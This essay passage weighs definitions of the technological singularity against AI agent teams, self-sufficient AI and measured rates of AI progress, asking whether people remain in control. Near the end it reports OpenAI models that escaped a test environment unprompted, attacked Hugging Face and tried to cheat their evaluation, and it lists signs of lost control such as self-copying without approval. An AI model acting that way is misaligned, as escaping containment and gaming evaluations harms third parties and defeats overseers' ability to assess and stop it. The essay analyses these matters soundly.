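Blake Elias proposes a neutral criterion that mentions people, in a Substack essay that calls the term "technological singularity" imprecise and unhelpful. A common definition has technology growing beyond human control, but Elias doubts that people control it even now, since society and technology usually influence individuals more than individuals influence them. People are still necessary, though. If everyone disappeared, data centres would rust, factories would stop and driverless taxis would run out of charge.

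Elias therefore looks for the point at which technology becomes autopoietic, meaning that it produces and maintains itself. *Why artificial "agents" are not (and won't be) proper agents* (Jaeger, 2023) uses the same concept to distinguish living things, which manufacture themselves and can set their own goals, from algorithms, which do neither. This distinction leaves open whether technology could meet Elias's criterion, because even though an algorithm cannot build the computer it runs on, a network of mines, factories, robots and power stations might be able to produce and maintain itself.

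Technology might come to depend on people who have little say in where it goes. Elias compares people to gut bacteria, which a person would struggle to survive without. The bacteria affect the person's mood and appetite but don't direct the person's life.

The criterion is objective, because what would happen without people does not depend on what anyone expects. It also does not rely on lists of milestones or fitted curves. But it is too easy to satisfy. A genetically modified bacterium is a product of technology, and it can feed, repair and copy itself without human help. Elias presumably has something larger in mind, so a usable version has to specify how much technology must survive and what it must be able to do.

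*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) gives a stricter version that applies only to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers AGI too vague a target for forecasts, so she asks when AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power supply, could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. The systems would have to repair their buildings, mine quartz, manufacture chips and eventually find new sources of energy and materials. Cotra also requires the robots and factories to be in place already, so ability alone is not enough.

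Forecasts for even this more precise milestone differ widely. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 10 years at more than half. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI, puts it at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest, such as fixing a machine at a particular mine in Chile. He also doubts that manuals contain everything that experienced chip factory workers know. Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to train AI on such knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

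Their discussion also suggests a way to measure progress before the milestone. Cotra would like to track how many people AI systems depend on, and guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions. We could ask the same question about an electricity grid or a food supply, so the measure can be technology-neutral. It is difficult to apply, because an engineer who maintains a chip factory also needs farmers and doctors, and nobody can remove the people to see what happens. Strikes and evacuations provide only partial evidence, since the people soon come back.

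The number of people technology needs can also change independently of how fast technology advances. It might stay in the millions throughout a rapid acceleration, or fall slowly to zero long after the acceleration has ended. Elias's transition and Potapov's singularity could therefore happen decades apart, and either could happen without the other.

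## Judging whether a transition is under way

A new level of control could arise while technology still depends on millions of people. To recognise one, an observer can combine Turchin and Joslyn's definition of a metasystem with the growth patterns that Turchin and Potapov expected. This gives a test with four parts:

1. Name the subsystems that the new system contains.
2. Name the mechanism that controls their behaviour and production.
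3. Check that the subsystems are multiplying.
4. Check that growth is faster than at the previous level, using the same measure for both.

The definition requires subsystems and a controller, so a candidate that lacks either is not a transition. Multiplication comes from Turchin's law of branching growth, and faster growth comes from Potapov. A candidate that lacks multiplication or faster growth might still be a transition, either at an early stage or outside an accelerating series.

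The computing examples in Principia Cybernetica show how the test works on a small scale. At its top level of control, a mechanical calculator carries out four arithmetic operations. In a computer of von Neumann's design, a stored program selects which operations the hardware carries out, which adds a level. Fortran, the first machine-independent programming language, added another, because a translator produced the program from what the user wrote. The number of operations computers perform has since grown enormously. But no one considers Fortran the singularity, so a transition can pass the test and still be minor.

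### The global brain

Heylighen and Joslyn's candidate in the 1990s was a global brain. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* defines it as the intelligent network that people form together with the computers, knowledge bases and communication links that connect them. Its subsystems are therefore people and computers. Like the alga and the fungus in a lichen, these are not copies of one system.

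It is harder to identify a controller in the global brain. Heylighen writes that "no individual, organization or machine is in control of this system", because its intelligence is spread over all its parts. His own 1995 definition requires a separate system to do the controlling, so the global brain is not a new level of control by that definition. The case is stronger under Turchin and Joslyn's looser usage. They accept that the first multicellular organisms merely held their cells together, and the web does at least that much for its users. The web also influences users' choices by recommending what to read and whom to work with, but this influence is weaker than that of hormones on cells because people can more easily ignore it.

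The definition also requires control over production, but parents, rather than the network, control how many people there are, and world population is growing by less than 1 per cent a year. Computers are multiplying much faster, but numbers alone would not create a new level. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress suggested that a new level emerges when a system has enough parts and they communicate fast enough. He pointed out that a brain has about 10 billion neurons and the Earth almost 10 billion people. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy because it does not explain how or why the new level would emerge.

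The world economy is growing more slowly than in the 1960s, so growth has not sped up for the system as a whole either. The global brain is at most a rudimentary transition.

### Teams of AI agents

Large teams of AI agents fit the definition better. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Google's Cogentic, for example, is a team of agents that run on the company's Gemini 4 model. Bauschard (2026) reports in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that Cogentic posted six papers on mathematics and computer science in one day.

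The subsystems are the agents in a team, which are often copies of one model with different instructions. This is very close to what Turchin and Joslyn meant by copies with variations.

A large team of agents does not necessarily have a controller. If 10,000 agents work on a problem separately and a person picks the best answer, only the person is above them. But if a lead agent divides up the problem, decides how many agents to start on each part and stops those that are getting nowhere, it controls both their behaviour and their production. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents, so at least some teams have a controller of this kind.

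The number of agents is almost certainly growing. GitHub, where developers build most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025. According to Anthropic, it was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Commits are only a rough guide to the number of agents, because one agent can make many commits and people make them too.

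A team can be a metasystem even if it disbands when its task ends. Turchin and Joslyn count an army as a metasystem, and armies disband too. But a lasting level of control needs something that keeps forming new teams, and at present companies and their customers do that.

Whether growth is faster than at the previous level depends on what that level was. If it was human science, agents easily meet this criterion, because their number can double in months while a human researcher takes years to train. If it was the single AI model, an observer would have to show that teams of agents improve faster than single models do. Rapid progress in AI does not show this, because single models are improving rapidly too.

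### Whether a person is always on top

Turchin and Joslyn qualify their computing examples. They write that when people use instruments such as computers, the control hierarchy "always has the human user on the ...". Stored programs and translators occupied levels below the user, who no longer chose individual operations but still chose what to compute.

A team of agents can be a transition of the same kind. A person sets a goal, a lead agent divides it into tasks, other agents write programs, and translators turn the programs into operations. This hierarchy has more levels than before, but a person still makes the choices at the top, so the transition happened below the highest level, or "in the provinces" in Turchin's terms.

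The word "always" has two possible readings. If an instrument is by definition something with a user, the remark can never be false, but it would no longer apply to a machine that had stopped being anybody's instrument. If the remark describes how computers work in practice, evidence could refute it. The following observations would count against it:

- AI systems choose which problems to work on, and people's requests no longer predict what they choose.
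- AI systems decide how many copies of themselves to run, and obtain the computers without anyone's approval.
- People try to stop or redirect a system, and its behaviour does not change.
- AI systems direct people's work, and nobody can overrule them.

A person can also be formally in charge while controlling very little. Suppose a manager approves 99 out of every 100 proposals from a team of agents. A yes-or-no decision with even odds provides one bit of selection, but these decisions average only about 0.08 bits. This low figure may be misleading, because the agents may have learned to propose only what the manager likes. An experimenter could test this by changing the manager's stated preferences. If the proposals change too, the manager is still in control.

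One early decision can also matter more than many later ones. Choosing one problem from 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits. The agents' choices as they work on the problem take far more, but everything they do depends on that first choice.

### How far AI research directs itself

In the companies' own accounts from 2026, people are still in charge but have less left to decide. By May, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic reports that people still set the goal but no longer need to specify the method. It finds large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, and says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

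In one of the company's experiments, researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

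Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude is therefore getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but it seldom improves on their good decisions.

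OpenAI uses a similar threshold. In September, the company said it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). It described the system as one for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ammon News, 2026, same title).

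Google has gone further in removing people from the middle of the process. It says no one contributed to Cogentic's six papers after the initial prompt.

In another case, during an internal evaluation in July 2026, two OpenAI models, without being asked, escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

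| Case | What people chose | What AI systems chose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's supervision experiment | The problem and the scoring rules | The hypotheses and experiments |
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks | Steps within each task |
| Google's six papers | The initial prompt | Everything after the prompt |
| The Hugging Face attack | The evaluation task | To leave the test environment and break into another company |

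The Hugging Face attack comes closest to a loss of control. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, argued against that reading to Quiroz-Gutierrez because the models were still trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. On this account, people lost control only of how the models pursued the task. The case is more worrying because the models were trying to cheat on the evaluation. Agents that learned to influence their own scores would partly control a mechanism that people use to control them.

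People may also give up control because they cannot keep up. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is merged. If people stopped reviewing code, AI systems would both write and check it, and people would only choose the goals and judge the results.

### Measured rates and the half-year threshold

Potapov predicted that the complexity of the next metasystem would double in less than half a year. Several measures of AI progress now double that quickly, although none of them measures complexity.

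| Measure | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that Claude achieves on a set piece of code | Rose from 3-fold to 52-fold between May 2025 and April 2026 | About 3 months |
| Code commits on GitHub | Rose about 14-fold from 2025 to mid-2026 | About 3 months |
| Length of tasks that AI agents can complete | Rises about 8-fold a year | About 4 months |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | Rose 8-fold from 2024 to spring 2026 | 5.5 to 7.5 months |

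The speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. People set the goal in advance, so the speed-up measures Claude's improvement at an assigned task rather than complexity or a new level of control. Its size also depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

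Anthropic reports that the length of tasks agents can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. In March 2024, its models could handle software tasks that take people four minutes. A year later they could handle tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. This measures what agents can do but gives little information about how they are organised, since an agent that completes a 12-hour task alone may control no other agents.

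The doubling time for Anthropic's engineers' output, measured in lines of code, depends on the starting point, because output was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb. It doubled every seven and a half months if we count from the middle of 2024, which is too slow to meet Potapov's criterion, but every five and a half months if we count from the start of 2025, which is fast enough. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity.

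Progress in mathematics has been too abrupt to express as a rate. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a decades-old partial result on the Riemann hypothesis but had not proved the hypothesis. According to Bauschard, a full proof followed three months later. A jump from a partial result to a full proof does not give a doubling time, however important the problem is.

Potapov also expected rapid growth to last for decades, while these rates cover a few years at most. Some of them cannot last, because if GitHub's commits kept rising 14-fold a year, the site would be receiving more than 500,000 times as many after five years.

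### Claims that the singularity has begun

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the Relentless podcast in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. News outlets used different definitions to explain the remark. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defined it as the moment when AI produces better results than people, and its expert thought Altman might be right. Quiroz-Gutierrez connected the remark with Altman's 2025 essay, which describes a gradual change in which new abilities become routine. The essay is the best guide to what Altman meant, but it sets no threshold, so almost any advance could confirm it.

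Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" the same month, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. He was more specific on 22 November, after Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, when he posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mark, *Elon Musk*, 2026). According to ifeng's *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026), he also called the proof another stunning achievement of superintelligence. He therefore treats the singularity as the arrival of superintelligence, one of the nine meanings that Sandberg listed.

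Others impressed by the same events thought superintelligence was still to come. Three days before Musk's post, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to the proof by warning that superintelligence was coming soon. He also denied that it was inevitable and urged people not to accept a "handover" of society to AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). His warning implies that the handover has not yet happened.

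The critics of Altman's claim set stricter conditions:

| Speaker | Has it begun? | What the singularity requires |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | A gradual transformation as AI takes on more abilities |
| Musk | Yes | Superintelligence |
| Bauschard | Yes | AI discoveries that help to build better AI |
| Jackson | No | AI that escapes control, sets its own goals and sustains itself |
| Riemer and Peter | No | Machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves |
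| Szczerba | No | A runaway cycle beyond human control |

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) write that "singularity" has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge. Their definition is narrower than his, which also allowed for enhanced people. They argue that today's models cannot make themselves smarter, because a model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Improving it takes another round of training, which people start.

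The fixed settings matter less for a definition based on control, because a controller can direct other systems without changing itself, as a thermostat does. The point about who starts the training is more relevant, but people can start a process, such as an avalanche, without controlling where it goes. People remain in control if they can still select what happens during training and afterwards, and so far they can.

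The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Szczerba, a commentator who sees no evidence of a runaway cycle. He would look for autonomy that increases faster than people's controls over it. This is close to asking who is in control, but because it concerns a trend, observers need not wait until control is completely lost. Agreeing on a test may not settle the matter, however. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) reported that two South African experts agreed on the test but disagreed on whether the singularity has begun.

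Bauschard's argument rests on a feedback loop. One of his examples is a method OpenAI published in October for multiplying large matrices, an operation that modern AI relies on. The method sets a record for the slowest growth in computation as the matrices get bigger. Such records often make no difference at practical sizes, so the example does not show that the loop has closed. Claude's help in proving the Riemann Hypothesis may be better evidence. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the same methods should work on anything people can test, including making better AI. Yudkowsky adds that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Their surprise is evidence about the prediction horizon, but not about control. Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude through the proof, so a person helped direct the work.

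By the control-based test, agent teams are probably a new level of control wherever a lead agent directs the others, but this level has formed below the people who set the goals. Even a transition at the top would continue the accelerating series if it arrived on time, so it would not be a singularity in Potapov's basic sense, which is the end of that series.

The date at which the series converges depends heavily on when each level counts as having arrived. If automation came in roughly 1955, the Internet in 1995 and agent teams in 2025, the waits are 40 and 30 years, so each is three-quarters as long as the one before. If this continues, the remaining waits add up to 90 years, and the series converges in 2115. If agent teams do not count until 2030, because they are still too short-lived, the second wait is 35 years. The remaining waits then add up to 245 years, and the series converges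 in 2275. Two intervals are far too few for a forecast, but the series has not ended under either set of dates.

Altman and Musk may mean something closer to Potapov's Essential Singularity, after which control systems are far more complex than before. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is one date for checking how close that is. If people still choose the researcher's problems and decide how many copies to run, it will be one more level below the user. If it makes those decisions itself and people cannot reverse them, Turchin and Joslyn's remark will no longer hold.
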